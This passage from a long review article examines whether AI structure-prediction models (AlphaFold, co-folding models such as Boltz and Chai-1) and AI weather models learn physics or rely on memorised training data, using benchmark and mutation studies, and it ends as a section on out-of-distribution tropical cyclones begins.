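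Training compared the predicted atom positions with measured ones from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of protein structures. It also hid some residues in the alignments and penalised the network for filling them in wrongly, so the network learned to use covariation without being given a formula for it. The developers built some geometry into the design, such as the triangles. But a conventional model of the forces between atoms is used only at the end, to correct bad bond geometry, and Jumper and colleagues found that this step does not make the structures more accurate.

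### Accuracy and the confidence score

At CASP14, the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å over 87 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold as units), leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so AlphaFold 2 typically placed the backbone to within the width of an atom. Its median error was 1.46 Å on 3,144 chains that entered the PDB after the training data cutoff and had no close relative in the training data.

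Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences. A protein can therefore be unfamiliar to AlphaFold 2 either because its structure resembles nothing in the training data or because the sequence databases contain few of its relatives. Unlike an X-ray classifier, the network gets new evidence about each protein from a database search, which complicates the direct-fit hypothesis.

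AlphaFold 2 also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, for predicted local distance difference test. It estimates the residue's lDDT, which can't be calculated without the true structure. lDDT is the percentage of distances between a residue and its neighbours in the true structure that the prediction reproduces to within a given tolerance, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. A small additional network learns to predict lDDT from the main network's final internal values.

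Jumper and colleagues compared the two scores on 10,795 chains newer than the training data. The best straight line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with an average pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. Individual chains scattered around the line. The correlation was 0.76, which means that pLDDT accounted for about 58% of the variation in accuracy. This is good calibration, but it is calibration on structures from the same archive as the training data, nearly all of them proteins stable enough for a laboratory to measure. pLDDT estimates how close a prediction is to the measured structure, and a high value doesn't mean that the protein is stable.

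### A finished structure is not a folding pathway

Some proteins fold in a single concerted step, and others pass through one or more intermediate shapes. AlphaFold predicts the final structure, although people often call its task "protein folding". Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) point out in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* that such a prediction does not show how the chain reaches that structure.

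Researchers tested whether the intermediate structures that prediction programs produce on the way to an answer resemble real folding. For 170 proteins, they used these structures to predict whether the protein folds in one step or several, then checked the predictions against laboratory results. The best of seven programs, RoseTTAFold, had an AUC of 0.675, lower than the 0.739 of a classifier that used only the length of the chain.

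The AlphaFold 2 test used a single trajectory per protein, supplied by DeepMind, and its accuracy was 0.613, compared with 0.656 for chain length. The trajectories were also a poor guide to which parts of a protein form first. For seven of nine proteins, the contacts in AlphaFold 2's intermediates barely overlapped with those in the measured intermediates.

Jumper and colleagues obtained AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures by training an extra structure module for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks, to see what final structure the network would give at that stage. For some proteins the network settles on a structure within a few blocks, while for a difficult protein from the COVID-19 virus it rearranges helices and strands through nearly all 48. These trajectories partly explain how the network computes a structure, but they can't explain how proteins fold, because Outeiral and colleagues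 show that they don't follow the order of events in a cell. A match would have been surprising, since nobody trained the network to reproduce that order.

The study is weaker as evidence for the claim in its title. A network could have learned which folded shapes are stable and still reach them by a route that no protein takes. Outeiral and colleagues acknowledge that the predictors may model the energy well near the final structure.

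### The case for a learned energy function

Proteins generally settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. Even a program that could calculate this energy for any shape would have to search an astronomical number of shapes to find the lowest. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suggest that AlphaFold 2 uses the alignment of related sequences to find roughly the right region of possible shapes, then uses a learned approximation of the energy to find the exact structure. By "energy" they don't mean a literal thermodynamic quantity, but a score that is best near the true structure and tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a shape.

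If they are right, AlphaFold 2 should be able to judge a proposed structure without any alignment. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. They gave the network the protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, after removing the decoy's own sequence and nearly all of its side chains so that these couldn't give the answer away. Their score for each decoy was

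pLDDT × pTM × similarity between the decoy and the network's output

Here pTM is the network's estimate of its TM-score, a measure of overall similarity from 0 to 1 on which values above 0.5 usually mean the same fold. The rank correlation between this score and the decoys' true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built to estimate the quality of structures, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function of the program Rosetta. AlphaFold 2 predicted these proteins' structures poorly without a template or an alignment, with an average TM-score of 0.408, even though it could identify good structures among the decoys.

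The 133 proteins had known structures, so AlphaFold 2 may have been trained on many of them. But the method also outperformed every entrant in CASP14's contest for ranking candidate structures, where the targets were new. Memorized structures can't explain that result, though familiarity with similar folds might. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) takes the middle position that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, which is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima.

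### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins are a harder test because the same sequence takes on two distinct structures. For example, the tail of the bacterial protein RfaH is a bundle of helices that refolds into a sheet of strands when the protein binds its partners. A good energy function should give both structures a good score.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) ran several versions of AlphaFold on 92 fold switchers, most or all of which were probably in the training data. They generated more than 280,000 structures, many with methods designed to make the output more varied. For 32 of the 92 proteins, at least one method produced both folds. They also generated about 280,000 structures for seven proteins outside the training data, and succeeded on one of the seven.

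Confidence scores were little help. With a method that runs AlphaFold 2 on small clusters of the alignment, about 30% of all structures matched neither known fold, and nearly 70% of the highest-ranked ones did. Chakravarty and colleagues also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking approach to pairs of folds, and it picked the lower-energy fold half the time, no better than chance.

Missing information explains only some of this. An earlier analysis had found evolutionary couplings for both folds in the alignments of 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold 2 still missed one of the folds in 35 of them. To look for memorised structures, the team gave AlphaFold 2 single sequences with no alignment and no recycling. Given only the tail of RfaH, it predicted the helical bundle in all 25 models, although the isolated tail forms a sheet in the laboratory. The helical form was probably in the training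 data, and it is hard to see another source for the prediction.

AlphaFold 2 also correctly predicted the paired form of XCL1, a human immune protein, from its sequence alone. Chakravarty and colleagues take this as another sign of memorisation, but this example is less convincing because a good energy function would make the same prediction. The seven proteins outside the training data are a small sample. Five are relatives of RfaH, and one has not been shown to switch folds. AlphaFold 2 was also never trained to list all of a protein's shapes. Jumper and colleagues describe its output as the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, and a network can predict that structure well while missing a rarer one.

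### Retraining without some of the structures

DeepMind did not release the code and data needed to retrain AlphaFold 2, so outsiders could not remove a structure from the training data and see what changed. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the system so that outsiders could run such tests. OpenFold is a fair substitute for AlphaFold 2, since according to *OpenProteinSet* it averaged 73.8 out of 100 on 90 domains from the next CASP round, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2.

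Ahdritz and colleagues then removed whole classes of structure from the training data, trained versions of the network on the rest, and tested them on the missing classes. The network still generalised well, even when the training data contained almost no examples of a basic building pattern, such as helices or sheets. This is evidence against the idea that the network simply looks up a stored fold, since it had few or no examples to look up. It doesn't establish that the network learned physics, though, because proteins with very different overall shapes can share small local pieces, and each test protein still came with an alignment containing evidence about its own contacts.

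Bryant and Noé built CFold, a retrained network whose training data included only one shape of each protein. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, CFold correctly predicted 57% of the omitted shapes, mostly ones that involved small or moderate changes such as two domains turning relative to each other. It systematically failed on fold switchers. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) used CFold to test the memorisation claim directly.

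These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The same design can predict a kind of fold that was missing from training, probably because the alignment contains evidence of it. When a protein's second fold was missing from training, the alignment was usually not enough to predict it. Some of AlphaFold 2's successes with fold switchers therefore probably depend on memorisation, but this is weak evidence about how it predicts the main fold of an ordinary protein.

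### Mutating up to 70% of a protein

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested whether AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, had learned the physics of folding or was matching patterns. They reasoned that if the network had learned why a protein chain folds, damaging mutations to the chain should change the predicted structure.

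They took 200 proteins published after the training data ended, half of them single chains and half complexes of several chains. In each half, 50 proteins had at least 30% sequence similarity to a protein in the training data, and 50 had no such relative. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and then 70% of each protein's residues, keeping the earlier changes at each step. They chose substitutions to do as much harm as possible, such as a large water-loving residue in place of a small oily one. Residues near the middle of the sequence, which more often lie in the protein's core, were up to ten times as likely to be replaced as those at the ends. Choosing buried residues directly gave almost the same results.

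The predicted folds hardly changed. With 40% of the residues replaced, the single chains still had the same fold on average as the prediction for the original sequence, by the TM-score threshold of 0.5, and so did more than 40% of the complexes. The predicted contact surfaces between chains were more sensitive to the replacements, and about half of them were wrong with 20% of the residues replaced. With 70% replaced, the original fold was usually lost.

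AlphaFold 3's confidence fell slowly as more residues were replaced. The model ranks its structures with a score based on pTM, and users commonly treat 0.6 or more as high confidence. The mean score was 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20% replaced. Deleting residues, which usually does more damage to a real protein, lowered the score faster, from 0.76 at 1% to 0.48 at 10%, but even at 10% most single chains kept their predicted fold. The team also mutated 15 fold-switching proteins at the sites known to trigger switching, and the predictions again stayed close to the original ones.

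ESMFold, which uses a language model trained on protein sequences and no alignment, behaved differently. Its predictions for the 100 single chains changed sharply between 20% and 40% mutation. For one protein at 40%, the TM-score between the predictions for the mutated and original sequences was 0.753 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.293 for ESMFold. ESMFold is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on ordinary proteins, and nobody knows whether its altered structures are closer to what the mutants would really do.

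### Memorised structures or the alignment?

Feldman and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold "may rely heavily on memorized templates rather than biophysical reasoning". The second part of this conclusion, that AlphaFold does not rely on biophysical reasoning, is well supported for badly damaged proteins. A network with a good model of the forces in a protein should not stay confident after someone fills the protein's core with the wrong residues.

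The first half is harder to accept, because proteins with relatives in the training data did not keep their folds discernibly longer than those without, as they should have if the network were falling back on memorised relatives. Feldman and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that they defined relatives by sequence, and a protein with a new sequence can still have a familiar shape. They found that AlphaFold 3's confidence in single chains rose with the similarity of the closest structure in the older archive (a correlation of 0.39) but not with sequence similarity to it (0.03).

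They also suggest that confidence reflects the availability of such templates more than the quality of the prediction, but their own figures don't support this. For the single chains without relatives, the ranking score correlated more strongly with accuracy against experiment (0.59) than with template similarity (0.51). For complexes without relatives, the gap was wider (0.72 and 0.43).

Another possible explanation is the alignment. In the main experiment the team mutated only the protein's own sequence and left the alignment of its relatives unchanged, so the network still received all the evolutionary evidence for the original fold. When the team rebuilt the alignments from the mutated sequences, the predictions changed slightly less, which they took to rule out an artefact. But a database search using a sequence that keeps 60% of its residues will probably still find much the same family,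 so the rebuilt alignments may contain the same evidence. This would also explain why the predictions of ESMFold, which uses no alignment, changed so much sooner. Feldman and colleagues list this buffering by the alignment among four possible causes. Another is that the training data consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins, so the network has had few examples from which to learn how severely disrupted sequences behave.

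The conclusion is also limited because Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the unmutated protein. A check against measured structures gave a similar result, but those were also structures of the unmutated proteins. Nobody made the mutants in a laboratory. Some lightly mutated ones may keep their fold, but it is very unlikely that most of those with 40% of their residues replaced do.

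Whatever the cause, an unchanged prediction gives protein designers weak evidence that a mutation is harmless, and a ranking score above 0.6 doesn't make that evidence much stronger. Feldman and colleagues recommend also checking designs with ESMFold. Finding out why the predictions don't change would require altering the alignment along with the sequence, and making at least some of the mutants to see which ones fold.

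## Predicting how drugs bind to proteins

Many drugs are small molecules that work by binding in a pocket on a protein. To improve such a molecule, chemists need to know how it sits there, including its orientation and which parts of the protein it touches. AlphaFold 2 handled only proteins, and it used an alignment of related sequences as evidence about each one. Its successors also predict how other molecules bind to proteins. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that the newer models have no comparable outside evidence about how a drug molecule binds. They must rely on the complexes in their training data, which is a reason to expect worse predictions for unfamiliar complexes. Most tests have found this pattern, but a large study of a single protein did not.

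### Docking and co-folding

Docking, the older method, starts from a known or modelled protein structure and usually holds it rigid. The program tries the drug molecule, or ligand, in many positions and shapes inside the protein's pocket and scores each of these poses. In the program DOCK3.7, the score adds up the electrostatic and van der Waals interactions between ligand and protein, with a correction for the water that the ligand has to shed. These scores are rough approximations, but anyone can check which terms made one pose score better than another.

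Co-folding models predict the structures of the protein and the ligand together. The user supplies the protein's sequence and a line of text that lists the ligand's atoms and bonds, but no protein structure. AlphaFold 3 is the best-known co-folding model, and Chai-1, Protenix, Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 have similar designs. They generate structures by diffusion, in which a network trained to remove noise moves the atoms step by step from random positions towards a plausible complex. Different random starts can give different structures, so researchers often generate 25 per complex and keep the one with the highest confidence score. In principle, a co-folding model can reshape the pocket to fit the ligand, which rigid docking can't do.

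By the usual test, a prediction is right if the ligand lies within 2 Å of its measured position. The distance is a root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD, over the ligand's n atoms (not counting hydrogen):

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom i, once the two proteins are lined up. Because the distances are squared, a few badly placed atoms can make a prediction fail. Suppose 15 of a ligand's 20 atoms are only 0.5 Å out of place, but the five at one end have rotated and are 4 Å off. The RMSD is √((15 × 0.25 + 5 × 16) / 20) ≈ 2.05 Å, so the prediction narrowly fails, even though three-quarters of the atoms are almost perfectly placed.

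Škrinjar and colleagues added a second condition because a co-folding model also has to predict the protein's structure correctly. They required a score above 0.8 on a version of lDDT that compares distances between the ligand and the protein. About 8% of predictions placed the ligand within 2 Å but failed this condition because the pocket around it was wrong.

### 2,600 complexes newer than the training data

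Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 complexes that entered the Protein Data Bank after 30 September 2021, when the training data of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 ended. A late release date doesn't make a complex unfamiliar, because laboratories keep publishing close variants of known ones. For each test complex, the team therefore looked for the most similar complex in the older archive, using the measure

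similarity = pocket coverage × overlap of the ligand poses

Pocket coverage is the percentage of residues around the test ligand that line up with pocket residues in the older complex. To measure the overlap, a program lays one ligand's three-dimensional pose over the other and scores how well their volumes and chemical features match, from 0 to 1. The similarity is the product of the two, so 90% coverage and an overlap of 0.5 give a similarity of 45.

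About 75% of the test ligands scored above 50. So did 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an older and widely used test set, which helps explain why co-folding models had done so well on it.

All four models had higher success rates on more familiar complexes. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, examined most of the benchmark and found that the top-ranked prediction was right for about 60% of complexes, averaged over seven models. Results for the least familiar complexes, with a similarity below 20, are much lower. On 90 ligands from this group, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports these success rates:

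| Model | Correct out of 90 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 26 | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 25 | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 19 | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 14 | 15.6% |

With so few ligands, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the order of the models is uncertain. IsoDDE, a newer commercial system from the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, may do better. The company says IsoDDE can model complexes far from its training data. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the company's own report from February 2026 gives IsoDDE a 50% success rate in this group, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3.

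Škrinjar and colleagues found that when models succeeded on complexes with low similarity to the training data, the ligand usually had at least 100 close chemical relatives in the training complexes. Many of these ligands are cofactors, helper molecules that many different proteins use. Models can apparently apply what they have learned about a molecule to a new pocket if they have seen it in enough others, but drug-like molecules rarely appear in that many pockets.

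Adding training data did not visibly improve generalisation. Boltz-2 could learn from about 20 more months of structures than Boltz-1, or over 25,000 more archive entries. More of the test complexes resembled Boltz-2's training data than Boltz-1's, but at a given level of similarity to its own training data, Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1. The direct-fit hypothesis would predict this result.

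Adding physics at the end of the process didn't change the trend either. Boltz-1x steers the diffusion away from clashing atoms and impossible geometry. Its structures are more physically plausible than Boltz-1's, but its success rate is the same.

### Were the unfamiliar complexes harder anyway?

Škrinjar and colleagues used redocking to test whether the unfamiliar complexes would have been difficult for any method. They removed the ligand from the measured structure of each complex and had the docking program GLIDE put it back, given the location of the pocket. When scored on the best of 25 poses, GLIDE did about equally well at every level of similarity. The unfamiliar ligands were therefore no harder to place by physical rules, provided that the program had the correct protein structure.

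That proviso matters because a co-folding model has to predict the pocket's shape itself. When the team docked ligands into AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins, success again fell as similarity to the training data fell, even when they supplied the pocket's true location. So some of the failures came from pockets with the wrong shape, and redocking can't show whether those shapes were equally easy to predict.

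The models usually found the right pocket. Even at similarities between 30 and 40, the test protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence and 80% of its pocket with the nearest training complex. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is unfamiliar ligand poses in otherwise familiar pockets.

*MIRAGE* (2026), which divides targets by protein family, offers some evidence that unfamiliar cases can be inherently harder. The docking program smina placed 86% of ligands correctly on targets from well-represented families but only 62% on novel ones. Boltz-2 showed a similar gap, scoring 66% and 46%. Without an alignment of related sequences, Boltz-2 still scored 66% on well-represented families but fell to 2% on novel ones. The alignment evidently supplies information the model didn't learn in training.

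To test how well copying alone would work, Škrinjar and colleagues wrote a procedure that took the nearest training complex, modelled the new protein on the old one, and laid the new ligand over the old ligand wherever their structures matched. It then adjusted the result to remove clashes. For familiar complexes, the procedure came quite close to matching AlphaFold 3, especially when judged by the 2 Å test alone. It had an unfair advantage, because finding the nearest complex required knowing the true pose.

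Škrinjar and colleagues state in their abstract that co-folding models largely memorise ligand poses. The copying experiment doesn't establish this by itself, because a model that had learned how binding works would also do well on complexes similar to its training data. Some individual errors are stronger evidence of memorisation. In one complex, all four models gave part of the ligand the wrong handedness, although the input specified the correct one. They may have copied a similar group from the nearest training complex.

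### Stripping, filling and inverting the pocket

A model that has learned the physics of binding should change its prediction when the binding pocket is destroyed. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this on CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's main energy carrier. They altered, in three ways, the 11 residues whose side chains touch the ATP. Replacing them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, stripped the pocket of its side chains. Replacing them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily, filled the pocket. In the third test, they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

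After the pocket was stripped, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom all still predicted the same binding mode for ATP. When the pocket was filled, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left the ATP entirely inside it, in some cases with overlapping atoms. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it somewhat but still tended to place it at the original site. None of the four changed the pose much in the inverted pocket.

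Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with physical simulations, which estimated how likely the ATP was to remain bound:

| CDK2 pocket | Probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 |
| Stripped | 0.42 |
| Filled | 0.00 |
| Inverted | 0.00 |

These figures weaken the stripping test as evidence. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone in a stripped pocket and nothing blocks it from entering, so a model that leaves ATP there isn't clearly wrong. The tests with filled and inverted pockets are much better evidence.

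Because CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, the team repeated the test on an inhibitor bound to MEK1, a complex the models had not been trained on. The three models that had placed this inhibitor correctly kept it in nearly the same pose after each of the three changes.

They then applied the changes to 285 complexes from a standard test set, using only AlphaFold 3. With every change, more than half of the ligands that it had originally placed correctly stayed in place. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, the ligand was in its natural pose in 78% of the intact pockets and 42% to 52% of the disrupted ones. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to the damage, but far less than it should.

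Changing the ligand instead gave mixed results. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase largely through hydrogen bonds, and the team blocked these one at a time by adding methyl groups. In the simulations, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 with one methyl group and to 0.06 with two. AlphaFold 3 placed the sugar gradually farther out of the pocket, while Boltz-1 still placed it nearby after every position was blocked. Chai-1 placed it outside the pocket after the first methyl group was added. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but it came too early according to their own simulations.

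The team also replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 had moved the ligand partly out of the pocket by the time its charge reached +3, but the other two models hardly moved it. The simulations did not reproduce the original pose with any of these altered ligands.

Masters and colleagues suggest that the alignment probably stays the same when the pocket changes, which may also be why AlphaFold 3 responds so little to mutations across a whole protein. They found no link between the number of training examples and how persistently a ligand stayed in place, which suggests that recall of individual complexes is not the whole cause. An alignment can indicate the protein's family, but it contains no ligands, so the model must have learned to associate that family with a particular pose from the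 training complexes.

A co-folding model also returns a complex even when the ligand doesn't bind. The only possible signs of trouble are an odd ligand position or a low confidence score.

### 489 unpublished complexes of one protein

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. Mac1 is part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. While looking for antiviral drugs, the team had measured about 1,000 structures of it with different ligands. No model could have trained on 551 of these because they were unpublished, and 489 of those were clear enough to test predictions against.

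| Method | Ligands placed within 2 Å |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 | 40% |

Here the deep learning method, which nobody can fully explain, clearly outperformed docking, which is based on physics that people can follow. Docking had a harder task than in the redocking experiment, because it had to fit every ligand into a single protein structure, measured with an earlier inhibitor. The test was easier than the one in Runs N' Poses, because it didn't require the contacts between ligand and protein to be right.

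Kim and colleagues then checked whether AlphaFold 3 did worse on ligands unlike those in its training data. They measured similarity in two ways. One was the share of a ligand's atoms that belong to the largest piece it has in common with another ligand. The other was the Tanimoto coefficient, which compares lists of small chemical features:

Tanimoto = features in both molecules / features in either molecule

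If one molecule has 30 features and another has 40, and they share 20, the coefficient is 20 / (30 + 40 − 20) = 0.4. Neither measure was meaningfully related to AlphaFold 3's error. The model placed some ligands to within 1 Å even though they scored low on both.

### Why the two studies may not conflict

Runs N' Poses suggests that accuracy depends heavily on similarity to the training data, whereas the Mac1 study suggests that it doesn't. A likely reason for the difference is that the models' training data already included Mac1 structures. Up to 326 of the team's earlier complexes, mostly with small fragments or early drug candidates as ligands, were public before the models' training cutoffs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these may have inflated the success rates. They add that Boltz-2 did worse than the others, although its later cutoff means it could have been trained on more Mac1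 structures.

A familiar pocket can't be the full explanation, because many of the failures in Runs N' Poses also occurred in familiar pockets. The rest may come from how the two studies measure similarity, although neither paper makes this inference.

The Tanimoto coefficient compares molecules by their atoms and bonds, while the measure in Runs N' Poses compares how they lie in the protein's pocket. Two molecules with quite different chemical structures can still lie in much the same way. All of the Mac1 ligands bind in the same active site, where many make the same few contacts, and most belong to four structural groups. The fragments in the training data probably make several of those contacts too. Many ligands that look new by the Tanimoto coefficient might therefore look familiar by the Runs N' Poses measure. Pocket coverage would also hardly vary within a single protein, leaving less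 variation in similarity with which accuracy could correlate.

If this is right, we would expect a model that learned where certain chemical groups go in this pocket to have a high success rate with no trend. Such a model does more than copy a whole pose, because it has to fit familiar pieces of a new molecule into place, but this requires much less than a general understanding of binding. Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that the models learn specific patterns of interaction rather than the deeper physics. One could test this inference by calculating pose similarity for the 489 complexes and checking whether AlphaFold 3 fails more often when similarity is low.

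The choice of similarity measure has misled researchers before. To check AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar complexes, its developers excluded proteins with more than 40% sequence identity to the training data and ligands above a threshold of chemical similarity. Škrinjar and colleagues show that such filters let through complexes that resemble training examples, with a similar ligand lying in a similar pocket in the same way. Masters and colleagues likewise describe the MEK1 complex they used as having low similarity to the training data, which did not include it. But the complex scores 46 on the Runs N' Poses scale, and MEK1 belongs to the kinases, one of the best-studied protein families.

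Pose similarity doesn't reliably predict accuracy either. Broster and colleagues describe a complex (7LY6 in the Protein Data Bank) with a similarity of only 4.6, for which every model got all 25 predictions right. Another (7UY4) has a similarity of 90.2, yet four of the six models tested on it produced no correct predictions. Broster and colleagues suggest that the models may use patterns in the training data that people haven't noticed and that no existing measure captures. Calculating pose similarity also requires the measured structure, so a chemist with a new molecule can't use it to decide whether to trust a prediction.

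### Confidence scores and repeated predictions

A chemist can judge a prediction by the model's own confidence score. For ligands, this is usually the ipTM, which estimates the accuracy of the predicted interface between the molecules. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the best cut-off for separating right from wrong predictions ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, these cut-offs sorted 70–90% of Boltz-1's predictions correctly and less than 75% of the other models'. The scores worked about as well for unfamiliar complexes as for familiar ones.

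Broster and colleagues obtained an average AUC of 0.757 for ipTM across seven models, with a range of 0.612 to 0.839. The score was almost useless for choosing among the 25 predictions for the same complex. Taking the highest-scoring prediction gave a success rate of 60.4%, compared with 58.6% for picking one at random. For about three-quarters of complexes, the choice made no difference because the 25 predictions were either all right or all wrong.

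Because of this pattern, Broster and colleagues ignored the confidence scores and measured how closely the 25 predictions agreed. To calculate their CORE score, they found the three poses nearest to each predicted pose, counted any distance above 2 Å as 2 Å, divided the average distance by 2 Å and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 1 means that every pose has at least three exact copies, and 0 means that no pose has a neighbour within 2 Å.

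| Measure | AUC | Correct in the highest-scoring tenth | Correct in the lowest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (CORE score) | 0.866 | 96.1% | 5.8% |
| Confidence (ipTM) | 0.757 | 92.1% | 27.3% |
| Pose similarity to training data | 0.771 | – | – |
| Ligand similarity (Tanimoto) | – | 80.8% | 24.9% |

Agreement between poses was the best guide to whether a prediction was right for the average model. The exact formula mattered little, since the plain average distance between poses had an AUC of 0.848. Agreement doesn't explain how the model arrived at a pose. A model can also return the same wrong answer 25 times, so close agreement is evidence that a prediction is right but doesn't guarantee it.

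Confidence in a pose is an even poorer guide to whether a molecule binds at all. Kim and colleagues examined molecules that docking had selected as promising for three other proteins and that laboratories had then tested. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores separated binders from non-binders with AUCs of 0.56, 0.61 and 0.46, the last slightly worse than guessing. Docking scores achieved 0.79, 0.77 and about 0.71. Kim and colleagues point out that the comparison favours docking, because docking had selected the molecules. But these molecules were also more diverse than the Mac1 ligands and less similar to the training data, as is usual at the start of a drug search.

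### The right pose in the wrong protein shape

Proteins often change shape when a ligand binds. In 20 of the Mac1 complexes, a loop of the protein opened by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings and only four of 19 flips in part of the backbone. It still often placed the ligand correctly, which would be odd if its predictions were based on how the two molecules fit together.

Sun and Head-Gordon (2026) studied this failure on a larger scale in *A curated benchmark for cofolding models on kinase conformational states*, using 2,225 measured structures of human kinases. Kinases are enzymes that switch between active and inactive shapes, and some drugs work by trapping them in an inactive one. A chemist therefore needs to know the protein's shape as well as the ligand's pose. Among predictions with good overall geometry, the top-ranked structure had the correct protein shape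 about 68% of the time for Boltz-2 and Protenix, 60% for Chai-1 and 35% for RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

Sun and Head-Gordon then looked at kinases that change shape when a given ligand binds, and generated 20 structures for each pair of kinase and ligand. For more than 40% of the pairs in each model's own training data, the model produced the ligand-free shape at least once and never produced the bound one. Three of the four models did even worse on pairs published later. Those test sets contained only 13 to 28 pairs, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

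A model that had memorised individual complexes would have returned the bound shape for the training pairs, so these failures don't look like memorisation. Sun and Head-Gordon think shapes common in the training data dominate the predictions and the particular ligand has too little influence. Comparing repeated predictions may not reveal the error. For about two-thirds of the kinase pairs, the three diffusion models gave 20 structures that were all right or all wrong about the protein's shape. The CORE score also compares only the ligand's positions. With the kinase MAP4K1, all four models placed the ligand correctly but got the shape of the same loop wrong.

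## AI weather models and storms outside their training record

Docking programs rely on rough approximations of physics, so they are a fairly weak baseline for judging a neural network. Physics-based weather models are a much stronger baseline, but AI models now outperform them on average. Researchers disagree about whether this also holds for weather more extreme than anything in the training data. The answer seems to depend partly on whether similar weather has already occurred elsewhere in the world.

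### Solving equations and learning from past weather

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and starts from an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each one. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate these values a short time later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. The model approximates processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds, but the equations don't limit it to storms that have already occurred.

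An AI weather model replaces these equations with a neural network:

state at time t + Δt = network(state at time t)

The step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours, and the network makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as the next input. Most of these networks are trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most also need a physics-based system to estimate the starting state. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models.

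Weather centres usually issue an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions or random perturbations. A common measure of its accuracy is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = average distance from the members to the observed value − ½ × average distance between two members

If two members predict 30 °C and 34 °C and the temperature turns out to be 33 °C, their average error is 2 °C. The average distance between members, over all four ways of drawing a member twice, is also 2 °C. The CRPS is the average error minus half that distance, or 1 °C, and lower is better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the CRPS of Google DeepMind's FGN was 25% lower than that of the physics-based ensemble run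 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and the CRPS of DeepMind's older GenCast was 17% lower.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading forecasting centres are making AI weather models operational. ECMWF is one of these centres, and a 2025 article in its newsletter announced that its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, had become operational (cited in Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*).

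### Deleting the strongest storms

A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data, to test whether a network could forecast them. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that needs little enough compute to be trained repeatedly.

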